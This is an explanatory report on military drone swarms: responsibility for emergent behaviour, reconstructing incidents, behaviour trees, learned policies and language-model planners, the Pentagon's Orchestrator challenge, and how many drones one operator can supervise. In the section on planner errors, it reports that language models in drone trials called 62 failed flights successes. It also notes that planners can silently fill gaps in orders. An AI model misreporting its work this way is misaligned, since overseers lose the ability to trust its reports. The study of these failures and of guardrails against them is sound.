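Suppose the group in the launcher hunt swerves around the mast and flies over a village, where the enemy shoots down a strike drone and its warhead kills someone. Nobody ordered the group to cross the village, and the crossing was not in any drone's plan.

Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, argues that swarms modelled on nature are inherently liable to escape human control, because they inherit the risks of natural swarms along with their ability to adapt. A swarm's behaviour arises from many interactions at once, so studying its members separately will not predict it. On this view, armed forces that want the benefits must avoid governing the swarm too much or too little, and so operate at what complexity theorists call the "edge of chaos". Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer some support, having found no general method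 for working out group behaviour from individual rules. If designers cannot work out how a swarm will behave, it is hard to say that they chose its behaviour.

The opposing view is that people made the decision earlier, when they wrote the rules and ordered the launch. Reynolds suggested the word "meta-animator" for someone who designs behaviour instead of motion, and compared the job to directing actors. Scharre's example is the Allied airborne landing in Normandy in 1944, which scattered paratroopers far from their planned positions. Small groups followed simple guidance and fought wherever they found themselves. Although no general chose these fights, they resulted from a landing that generals had ordered.

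Each of the paratroopers could judge a situation and answer for a shot, but a drone that applies a matching rule can do neither. All the responsibility therefore falls on the people who designed and launched the group, and each may lack knowledge that the other has. The designer has never heard of the village, and the commander, who knows about it, may not know what the matching setting does.

The commander's share of the decision depends on how much the commander can adjust. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) compares two American air-defence systems. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write rules for each mission, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose among modes that others programmed in advance. Some analysts therefore say that Aegis carries out the intent of its commander, while Patriot carries out the intent of its designers and testers. A swarm with factory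 settings would resemble Patriot in this respect.

The second view is stronger as long as someone has tested the range of possible behaviour. A commander who launches the group knowing that it may fly anywhere in the box has accepted every route inside the box, including routes over the village if the village is inside. But if the group behaves in a way that no test revealed, which a wrong simulation setting could cause, the commander decided to take an unknown risk by launching it. The commander may still be responsible, but that does not mean anyone weighed flying over the village against going around it. A central planner could at least have scored both routes, and a supervisor could have asked to see them.

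### What an investigator could reconstruct

Under central control, an investigator could start with one log of the shared picture, the scores, the chosen plan and the orders. Running the same software on the same inputs should normally produce the same plan. In the truck example, this would reveal that the choice depended on a value of 3, and the settings file might show who entered it. But if the controller was aboard a drone, the log could be lost with it.

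A hierarchy spreads the evidence among the leaders. An investigator would have to compare what a squad leader detected with what it reported upwards, because its summary may have omitted an important fact.

With consensus, an investigator would need to establish which drone had which bid on record, and when. That would require logs from many drones, with clocks that agree to within a fraction of a second. Neighbours may have copies of a destroyed drone's last bids, but in a system like Horaira's, the claims of destroyed drones disappear from every table within a limited time. This lets the group repair itself, and it would also erase the evidence unless the drones kept a separate history.

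Emergent coordination produces no plan, bids or rejected options, so an investigator would have to simulate the flight again from positions, sensor readings and settings. Verdoucq and colleagues had nearly ideal conditions for this, with every control message on record and all the drones available afterwards. But the drones reported their positions only once a second, which was too coarse for the analysis, so the researchers had to estimate the movements in between. Near the sensitive range, a small error in these estimates could make the simulated group turn the other way. In war, strike drones also destroy their own memory when they hit a target.

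*Towards applied swarm robotics* (Kegeleirs and Birattari, 2025) treats scattering data across a swarm as an advantage, because anyone who captures one robot gets only a fragment. An investigator who recovers one drone would also get only a fragment. Drones could send a continuous record to the ground, but that would use the bandwidth that leaderless coordination is supposed to save, and the transmissions could reveal the drones' positions.

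### Why most systems are mixtures

None of the French quadcopters was the leader, but they all depended on a ground control centre. Each had its own control program, which received positions from the centre and sent commands back through it. The centre also handled take-off and landing and enforced a geofence, a boundary the drones could not cross. Losing the centre would have stopped the experiment.

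Military products often combine these forms of control too. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* (2026) describes a French system in which drones work collectively under a single operator. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Chinese state electronics company CETC defines a swarm partly by "collective emergence", but the article's example of Chinese progress, the Atlas system, includes a command vehicle.

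Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, regard such arrangements as a failure. They interviewed at least a hundred specialists and reported no evidence of true swarming anywhere, only groups that depended on one operator or a lead drone and so had a single point of failure. Bates runs a company that sells software for distributed systems, which is a reason for some caution, but their description of current practice is plausible. Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026), on a German project to build a decentralised network, likewise notes that multiple drones are still normally controlled centrally, via mobile networks.

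It makes sense to mix the forms because the decisions in a mission have different requirements. Avoiding collisions requires quick responses to nearby objects, so local rules suit it. Dividing up targets requires comparing options across the group, which an auction or a central planner can do. Permission to use force must come from a person with engagement authority. Scharre suggests a similar division, with local rules for tactics, central software for the level above and people for strategy, and adds that a group could change its form of coordination as bandwidth changes. Kegeleirs and Birattari also argue that swarms should use central components where useful.

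In the launcher hunt, local rules might keep the drones apart, an auction might assign tasks, and a supervisor might approve each strike through the relay drone. If the enemy shoots down the relay, the remaining drones can still avoid one another and divide the search. Whether they can still attack depends on what the commander authorised before launch.

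## Scripts, trained policies and language models as planners

Once the commander has set the limits, part of the software chooses what the group does next. Engineers can write this part by hand as a behaviour tree, train it as a learned policy, or use a language-model planner. In a language-model planner, a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text) turns a spoken or written order into tasks. The choice determines how much testers can find out before launch and how much the software has to interpret the order.

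### A behaviour tree for a scout

A behaviour tree is a branching script that the software works through from the top several times a second. It has four basic types of node:

- A condition node checks a fact, and succeeds or fails.
- An action node does something. It counts as running until it finishes, and then succeeds or fails.
- A sequence node goes through its branches in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running. It succeeds only if all of them succeed.
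- A fallback node goes through its branches in order and stops at the first that succeeds or is still running. It fails only if all of them fail.

A simple tree for a scout in the launcher hunt has a fallback node at the top, with three branches:

1. Sequence: battery below 20 per cent (condition), fly home (action).
2. Sequence: launcher detected but not yet reported (condition), circle it (action), send a report (action).
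3. Search the next strip (action).

At launch the battery is full, so the first sequence fails at its condition. The scout has found nothing yet, so the second fails too, and the scout searches. When its camera detects a launcher, the second sequence takes over. The scout circles the launcher, sends its report and goes back to searching.

If the battery falls to 19 per cent while the scout is circling, the first branch takes over and the scout flies home without sending the report. Swapping the first two branches would get the report sent but risk losing the scout. An engineer who orders the branches is therefore deciding what losses are acceptable, perhaps without realising it.

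Trees are easy to read and test. This one has two yes-or-no conditions, so there are only four combinations to check. Twenty conditions give about a million, which a computer can still check. Failures come from situations for which nobody wrote a branch. Suppose the enemy has shot down the relay, so the report cannot get through. The scout briefly resumes its search, but on the next pass through the tree the air-defence launcher still counts as unreported, so the scout circles it again and keeps doing so until its battery runs low. A tester who tried the tree with a broken radio would soon find this loop, and one more branch would fix it.

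### Training with rewards

Nobody writes out a learned policy. In reinforcement learning, a common way to produce one, a simulator runs the mission many thousands of times and gives a reward, which is just a number, after each step. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many simulated missions.

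Suppose the reward is 10 for finding a launcher and −20 for losing a drone. If a scout is certain to find a launcher by flying close, and nothing else affects the reward, the flight has a positive expected reward when the chance of losing the scout is below a half. If the penalty is 40, the chance must be below a quarter. These numbers express the same judgements as the weights in task allocation, but they are harder to change because a new reward means training the policy again, unless the designers made the penalty for losing a drone one of the policy's inputs.

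Groups of drones often learn together and then act separately. During training, a second program called a critic receives everything in the simulator, including the hidden launchers, and estimates how well the whole group is doing. Each drone's policy receives only what that drone's own sensors and radio would supply. The reward is shared, so when one scout finds a launcher, all eight drones earn the 10 points, although seven may have contributed nothing. The critic's estimates help the algorithm identify which drones' actions mattered. After training, the engineers discard the critic and load the policies onto the drones, which need no leader in flight. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that used reinforcement learning to choose targets and flight paths together among moving obstacles.

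A trained policy produces an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. If the enemy hides its launchers under a new kind of netting, the scouts will still act, and nothing in the policy's output will mark the action as a guess. Testers can run a million simulated missions and count the failures, but they cannot read the policy to find out what it will do in the next mission. The policy may also have learned to pursue the wrong goal.

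### From a spoken order to tasks

Suppose the commander says, "Scouts, search the quarry first, report any launchers and stay north of the road." Speech recognition turns this into text, and the language model uses the text to fill in a structured form, usually in a machine-readable format such as JSON. The form lists the drones (both scouts), the action (search), the place (the quarry), what to report (launchers) and the limit (stay north of the road). A rule checker written in conventional code rejects the form if it contains an action the drones cannot perform or a place outside the geofence. Otherwise, task allocation divides the quarry between the scouts, and behaviour trees carry out the work.

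*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a design. It uses a small language model because large models on remote servers respond too slowly, and it confines the model to filling in the form because language models sometimes invent things. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) let the model write the whole behaviour tree, but the software accepts the tree only if every action in it is on a list of permitted actions. After testing eleven models, they concluded that such checks were necessary however well the model wrote.

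Other designs go much further. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025), on combat between groups of ground vehicles, argues that the model changes from an interpreter into a "central commander" that also does the tactical planning. Such planners already work outdoors, at least on peaceful tasks. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) used one to direct a drone and a ground robot over distances of up to about a kilometre. The robots could adapt when the user changed the order midway.

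A rule checker can catch only errors that a rule can describe. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, treat the language model as an "untrusted commander" and run every command through fixed checks. They ran 110 trials, mostly simulated, to see whether a drone would leave its geofence. The models declined to cross it in 48, and the checker blocked the command in the other 62. But the checker would allow a command that sent the scouts to the wrong quarry if that quarry was inside the geofence.

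A person may notice such a mistake. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) describes drones that carry out a plan only after the operator confirms it, and concludes that this completely removes the risk of the model's errors during execution. That conclusion is too strong, since a busy operator can confirm a plan with a mistake in it.

### What language-model planners get wrong

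Zhang and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology gave language models 1,500 plain-language tasks for groups of 3 to 30 simulated drones. The models received information about targets and obstacles only when a drone came near them. The best combination of model and planning framework passed 70 per cent of the tasks, at a cost of about $60 for all 1,500. It passed 97 per cent of the deliveries but only 54 per cent of the tasks that required several drones to coordinate.

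Many failures were near misses. On average, the best planner met 85 per cent of the conditions in each task, but a task failed if even one drone missed its target. The planner met 99 per cent of the conditions about flying a given distance in a given direction, but when a drone had to photograph a particular target, the target was in the picture only 52 per cent of the time. Switching to a better language model within the same framework raised the pass rate from 58 to 70 per cent.

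In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had six language models direct ten simulated drones through four missions, ten times each. With a planning tool to work out the positions, GLM 4.7 covered an area and landed every drone safely in all ten runs. GPT-5.2 succeeded in two, because it often got the drones into position but didn't finish landing them. Forming a star was harder, partly because the tool was designed to send the drones across one another's paths, and the best model succeeded in six runs.

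In the mission closest to a military order, the drones had to collect readings from ground sensors and switch on a field's irrigation if, and only if, average humidity was below 57 per cent or average temperature was above 30 degrees. GLM 4.7 applied this rule correctly every time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in nine runs out of ten, but made the right decision in only four. GPT-5.2 tended to switch on the water when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended to leave it off when it should have been on. Given correct readings, a behaviour tree would get this right every time with a few lines of code. These models are about a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

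Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, compared having a model fly four simulated drones directly with having it give written orders to four copies of another model, each of which flew one drone. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in 50 per cent of missions as the pilot of all four drones and 93 per cent as the commander. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 47 and 87 per cent. Direct control did worse partly because it was slower. The group moved about 8 times a minute when one large model had to choose every move, compared with 29 when each drone had a separate pilot. Small models also often gave all four drones the same move.

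In the hardest mission, the drones had to find three numbered signs, add the numbers and fly down the corridor marked with the total. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 succeeded 80 per cent of the time, and no other commander exceeded 40 per cent. With two real drones, Gemini succeeded in five flights out of six and Claude in three. In most of the failed flights the drones did not find and read all three numbers, and in a few the commander misread or misadded them.

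Park and colleagues also trained a small model on examples of flying. Its success rate as the pilot of a single drone rose from 0 to 31 per cent, and in real flights it beat the much larger models because it responded faster. But the training made it worse at commanding, the level of decision above piloting, where its mission success rate fell from 33 to 3 per cent.

Two of the errors that Ramos Silva and Burke found, mostly with single drones, matter more for a group. Of 124 flights that failed, the model reported 62 as successes. In 28 of these, the false report could be traced to a message from the control software, often the word "success", sent after the software accepted a command but before the drone moved. Models also have no clock. When told to hold position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in 26 of 110 trials and moved on before eight seconds in 53.

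None of these tests included an enemy, jamming or weapons, and some of the samples were small. Success rates also depended so heavily on the model that they will go out of date quickly. The mistakes about time and completion are a better guide to design, because ordinary code can handle both. A timer can end the hold, and the drone's position data can show whether it arrived.

| | What testers can check beforehand | Failure outside expected conditions | Interpretation of the order |
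|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree | Every branch | Repeats an action or falls back on a default | None, because people turned the order into conditions in advance |
| Learned policy | Samples of its behaviour in simulation | Takes some action anyway, with no sign that it is a guess | Little, because the reward fixed the aims during training |
| Language-model planner | All the rules in the checker, but only samples of the plans | Produces a plausible plan with the wrong target or time, or a false report | A great deal, and afresh for each order |

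A behaviour tree is the safest choice for a mission that people can describe fully in advance. The argument for using language models is that they could handle orders nobody foresaw.

### "Hold position unless a threat crosses Line Birch"

Suppose the commander gives the eight drones this order after they have searched the square. Line Birch is a line on the map. A lieutenant would probably accept the order without asking questions, but a planner has to settle several things before carrying it out.

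- **What is a threat?** A launcher fits the target profile. A soldier with a shoulder-fired missile is a greater danger to low-flying drones but may not fit it, and a farmer's truck may look like a launcher. The planner also needs to know how confident an identification must be.
- **What counts as crossing?** A vehicle may stop with its front wheels over the line, or cross and turn back. An enemy drone may fly over it. A launcher can stay behind the line and fire a missile across.
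- **What follows?** The order gives the condition for no longer holding position, but not what to do then. The drones could report, follow, withdraw or attack, and attacking would require engagement authority. The order also leaves open whether one drone responds or all eight, and whether they go back to holding once the threat has gone.

Even the crossing needs a decision about how much evidence to require. Suppose a tractor is parked 20 m short of the line, and the scouts' estimates of its distance from the line have a random error with a standard deviation of 30 m. About one estimate in four will put it on the wrong side. Over ten independent estimates, the chance of at least one false crossing is about 95 per cent. Requiring three consecutive estimates beyond the line reduces that chance to about 10 per cent, but delays the response to a real crossing.

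An engineer has to answer all these questions before a behaviour tree will run. A learned policy can accept the order only if its training included similar orders. A language model can accept it immediately, but may fill the gaps without reporting that it has done so. *CLARA* (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, tend to overestimate their understanding of vague commands and often produce results far from what the person wanted.

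The obvious remedy is for the planner to ask. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a household robot that asks a question and offers a short list of possible answers when an action or a place is unclear. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a user asked for "the vase Anna gifted me" in "my bedroom", and the planner asked which vase and which of four bedrooms. It completed the task when the user answered, but not when it received a fixed automatic reply. Another approach is to infer the meaning from examples. *Masked IRL* (2025) gives a language model the instruction "Stay away" and a demonstration in which the robot avoids a table, so that the model can work out that the robot should stay away from the table.

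The checks in *CIRRA* would catch a line that was missing from the map, but not the word "threat", which is neither an action nor a place. The planner should ask any questions before launch or as soon as the order arrives, because if the relay is lost, no one can answer them and the drones have to act on whatever the planner settled earlier.

People routinely fill such gaps in orders, and armed forces train them to do it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, the practice behind mission-type orders, in which the commander also states the purpose and the acceptable risk. A lieutenant who knows that the drones are there to protect a convoy at dawn will see that the parked tractor doesn't matter. A planner can use a stated purpose too, but the lieutenant also relies on shared training and a commander's trust, which nobody can write into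 an order.

The order has the same form as the irrigation rule, so a model that errs like GPT-5.2 would end the hold too readily, and one that errs like DeepSeek V3.2 would let a real threat pass. A better design would use the language model only once, to turn the order into a precise rule that the commander could read and correct. A behaviour tree could then check the line several times a second.

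### The Pentagon's Orchestrator challenge

The US armed forces want software that accepts orders in this way. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes the group as essentially a renamed Replicator, a programme that set out to buy thousands of small drones quickly and missed its August target. Commanders cannot spare enough troops to fly such drones one at a time, as Ukrainian units do. Earlier Navy trials were modest. In one, about a dozen boats made very simple manoeuvres, and another involved choreographed flights.

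The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest with up to $100 million in awards and an application deadline of 25 January. Entrants' software had to turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch commands into machine actions, work with any make of vehicle, and coordinate whole fleets. The contest would run in sprints of increasing difficulty, and a company that failed one would drop out. No new company could join after the first sprint had begun. Companies that performed well would move straight to follow-on contracts.

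Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". He also insisted that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. These aims are not easy to combine, because a menu can force the commander to fill in every field, whereas a commander using plain language can easily leave out what should happen after a crossing without noticing.

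Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies the Pentagon had selected. According to people familiar with the matter, its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority. DroneDJ (2026) identified Applied Intuition as the leader of one of the bids. The Decoder reported that SpaceX and xAI had entered as well, and that several defence officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translating commands.

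That restriction would keep the language model out of task allocation and the strike, which removes many of the errors that Iannoli, Zhang and Park measured. The form the model fills in determines whether it also stays out of decisions about force. If the commander has approved a fixed list of threats and the rule checker rejects blank fields, translation is close to clerical work. But if the model can write "any vehicle" where the commander said "threat", it can widen the range of possible targets before the targeting software runs. Soldiers on the radio guard against this kind of change by reading orders back, and the software could do the same with the completed form.

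Other companies are building systems that handle both planning and execution. Scout AI says its Fury Orchestrator builds a plan from the commander's intent, submits it for approval, gives each vehicle its task in natural language, and adjusts the plan as the situation changes. TechSpot describes a company demonstration in which a ground vehicle released drones and one of them blew up an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. The two accounts are compatible, since a person may approve a plan and then leave the software to adjust it.

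Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google told the government on 11 February that it would not continue in the contest, although its submission had been among the successful ones. Records that Bloomberg reviewed indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme, which it described as a way for one operator to direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. The Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

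## How many drones one person can supervise

Putting one operator in charge of a mixed fleet raises the old military problem of span of control, the number of subordinates or vehicles that one person can direct effectively. Armies keep this number small, so a company commander gives orders to a few platoon leaders instead of a hundred soldiers. It has been smaller still for drones, since a single Predator needs a crew of two. *GURU* (2026) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put the usual figure for military uncrewed aircraft at one or more operators per vehicle. DARPA has also run trials in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them without radio contact or GPS.

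### Fan-out and waiting time

In robotics, the number of robots that one person can operate at once is the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person then needs to get it working properly again. Each robot takes up $IT$ seconds out of every $NT+IT$, so the fan-out is

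$$FO=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1$$

If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, it takes a seventh of a person's time, so one person can operate seven drones.

A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot driving towards a target can go unattended longer if it drives more slowly, but it arrives later. A robot that accepted its orders in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take more effort than it saved. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing.

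Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, object that the formula assumes every vehicle gets attention as soon as it needs it. People solve complex problems one at a time, so if two drones need help at once, one of them waits. A drone also waits when the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add these two delays together as waiting time, $WT$. (They count a third delay, while the operator works out what to do, as part of the interaction.) The corrected formula is

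$$FO=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1$$

Ten seconds of waiting cuts the seven drones to four.

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 10 s | 0 s | 7 |
| 60 s | 10 s | 10 s | 4 |
| 60 s | 10 s | 20 s | 3 |
| 60 s | 5 s | 10 s | 5 |
| 120 s | 10 s | 10 s | 7 |

In this example, a faster interface that halves the interaction time adds only one drone, because the waiting remains.

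Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four highly autonomous aircraft attacking air defences. When their formula for how many aircraft one person can supervise included the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator, the predicted number fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators did not notice that an aircraft needed them. Even when the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, the reduction was 36 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula's result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction. They also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time.

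Other estimates vary with the work involved. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) collects estimates that one operator can supervise five combat drones in a mission against air defences, eight munitions that search for their own targets, or twelve Tomahawk cruise missiles. The Tomahawk operators made only mission-level decisions, and the estimate for the munitions assumed forms of coordination that were not yet in service.

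### Commanding the group as a whole

Both formulas assume that each vehicle needs separate attention. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes the operator's effort in this case as $O(n)$, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of robots. If the operator instead draws a search area on a map and the software divides it up, the effort is $O(1)$, the same for any number of robots. At ten seconds per order, sending out 80 drones individually takes more than 13 minutes, while drawing one area for all of them takes ten seconds.

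A group controller lets one person direct many drones only while a single order suits the whole group. Kolling notes in *Human-Swarm Interaction* that an operator who splits a swarm into several parts has to manage each part like a separate robot. Approving weapon releases also still takes effort proportional to their number, because the operator has to authorise them one at a time. A group controller can therefore remove the limit on how many drones one person can send to search, but it doesn't change how many strikes that person can judge.

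The operator also may not see individual drones, because a display may show only the group's average position and spread. Kolling and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators with such a display searched for targets and navigated just as well, despite errors in the robots' positions. But an average can hide a serious problem. If one of the eight drones in the launcher hunt strays 800 m towards a village, the group's average position moves by only 100 m. To notice, the operator would need an alert about that drone or a reason to look for it.

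### When it is better to wait

An operator who notices something odd may make it worse by intervening at once. A swarm takes time to settle after an order, and a new order can disturb that process, so the swarm may do better if left alone for a while. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence, and Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied it in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*.

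An operator watching the French quadcopters slowly loosen their formation, for instance, might have sent a second command to make a correction that was already happening. A slow radio link makes this mistake more likely because the operator's screen is out of date.

Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a swarm moving into one formation and chose when to order it into another. Giving the order as early as possible did not always get the swarm into the second formation soonest. People had trouble identifying the best moment, although a display that used the swarm's own control algorithm seemed to help.

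In another experiment, Kolling compared the scores of 32 people directing swarms to collect information with those of a simple autonomous swarm. The autonomous swarm did better in open terrain. People adapted well to more complicated maps, where the standard behaviours no longer came with guarantees. So there is a case for leaving a swarm alone when conditions match its designers' assumptions and intervening when they do not.

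Neglect benevolence is a weaker reason to wait before intervening when the drones are armed. Waiting a few seconds for a formation to settle does little harm, but if a drone is diving at the wrong vehicle, those seconds may be the last chance to stop it. An observer also can't easily tell whether an operator is waiting deliberately or has missed the problem.

### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA's OFFSET programme tested large groups outdoors, with a goal of up to 250 air and ground robots. Its last field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of the two people who took turns as one team's swarm commander, and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

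The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and stood over a model of the town. A typical order was to survey a building, and the software chose suitable robots nearby. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan divided into phases that the commander could start one at a time.

A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded speech and background sound. Neural networks combined these measurements into a workload score every five seconds. Adams and colleagues counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) reached that level. In the busiest 35 minutes, when the team was sending out as many robots as possible in front of visitors, the share was 16 per cent. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

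The number of vehicles does not explain these results well. The highest share of overload in any shift, over 9 per cent, came when the commander had only 26 simulated vehicles. The longest overload came while the team was restarting its software after radio failures. In the last shift, with 190 real and simulated vehicles, the commander whose workload the researchers measured was never overloaded, although a second commander shared the work.

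The commanders found choosing individual robots hardest. In one shift the software could not reliably tell real drones from simulated ones, so a commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Commanders normally gave blocked robots time to find their own way out, but on the visitors' day the commander intervened sooner, and the workload score rose. At other times the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old, and one commander recalled "flying blind".

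The 3 per cent figure might not hold for other people or in war. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated the visual part of the workload using an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft, which could hide moments when the commander had too much to look at. On the other hand, stress probably raised some scores by increasing the commander's heart rate. Rain moved four of the twelve shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. Even on the visitors' day, the commander's total of 103 different vehicles included 30 simulated ones.

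The robots also had an easier task than they would have in combat. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a tag could look up what it represented. A robot "neutralised" an enemy by getting close enough to make a Bluetooth connection. The commander had no useful live video outdoors. The exercise therefore showed that one trained person could send out and redirect about a hundred robots, but it did not test how long that person would need to decide whether an unclear target was a launcher or a truck. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable identification could increase the workload.

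The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for accidents and walked through the launch area to revive "neutralised" drones. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also from the OFFSET programme, lists five human roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitors the robots' health, a field officer and support staff. The commander follows the situation and the operator turns the plan into orders for the swarm, so the person who controls the most robots is not the one in command.

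Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing a group's size in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental effort. Compared with when the group had been its new size all along, people tended to report the same effort or more after it shrank by two drones, and the same or less after it grew by two. This pattern disappeared when the size changed by eight or more, but large increases made people less accurate.

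These effects were modest, and software could usually detect a lost drone without help. Still, they suggest that losing a couple of drones does not immediately make a supervisor's job easier, even before counting the work of replanning. Hunt and colleagues also think it is impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all tasks. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) cites a case of one person supervising 174 vehicles, but still describes meaningful human control of swarms as a significant challenge.

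### Approval and veto

The number of strikes one person can supervise depends on whether that person must approve each strike (in the loop) or can only veto strikes (on the loop).

Suppose a large group of drones proposes 40 strikes in ten minutes. A supervisor who does nothing else has 15 seconds for each, or 10.5 seconds to stay within the 70 per cent limit. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the supervisor can check only 20 of the 40. If every strike needs approval, the other 20 do not happen and some launchers may escape, but if the supervisor only has a veto, those 20 go ahead unchecked.

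Experiments have not consistently favoured either approval or a veto. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite work by Ruff and others in which approval gave the best performance, awareness and trust with up to four drones. In other experiments, performance under approval fell sharply as the workload rose, and a veto improved the scheduling of several aircraft. A veto is more useful when failing to act is dangerous, as when a reactor close to failure must be shut down. It is harder to justify an attack on a misidentified vehicle by the danger of not acting.

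Either method can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. During the war in Iraq, Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, as in the example of 40 strikes. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the crews lacked training. Automation bias also occurred in an experiment by Dunlap and others in which operators had to approve proposals. The operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and with more automation, they attacked more objects that were not targets.

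### Fighter pilots with three to eight drones

The US Air Force faces this problem with collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with its crewed fighters. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the service's acquisition office, warned of "drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft and sensors are connected. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and that it is unclear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage.

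A pilot also has a fighter to fly. Suppose that takes half the pilot's time, and each drone needs 10 seconds of interaction after 10 seconds of waiting. Supervising three drones then requires a fan-out of six, and supervising eight requires a fan-out of 16. By the corrected formula, each drone would have to operate unattended for 100 seconds in a group of three and for five minutes in a group of eight, which is a long time in air combat.

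Cropsey wants the pilot's decisions to be simple, and compares the ideal system to a phone, which is complex inside but easy to use. Simpler decisions would shorten the interaction time. However, software would have to reduce a large amount of sensor data to a few options, and the pilot could not choose a target or course of action that the software had left out.

### Does a larger span mean less authority?

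The argument that mission-level autonomy amounts to command authority rests on the limits of human attention. Each extra drone takes some of the supervisor's attention, and with enough drones, the supervisor has formal power over every strike but no time to use it.

The rate at which decisions arrive is a better guide to a supervisor's workload than the number of drones. Extra drones add to the workload if they bring more decisions of the kind the supervisor has to make. But a hundred drones mapping a coastline may produce no strike decisions, while a few armed drones in a crowded area may require constant judgement. The Patriot crews supervised only one system, and 15 seconds was still too little time to decide.

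Supervising more drones can leave a person more time for important decisions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues observe that an operator who flies one drone by hand has little attention left for the mission. If software flies and navigates eight drones, their supervisor may have more time to consider each target than that operator had. The supervisor has handed the software the routes and probably the division of tasks, but not the use of force or the decision to stop.

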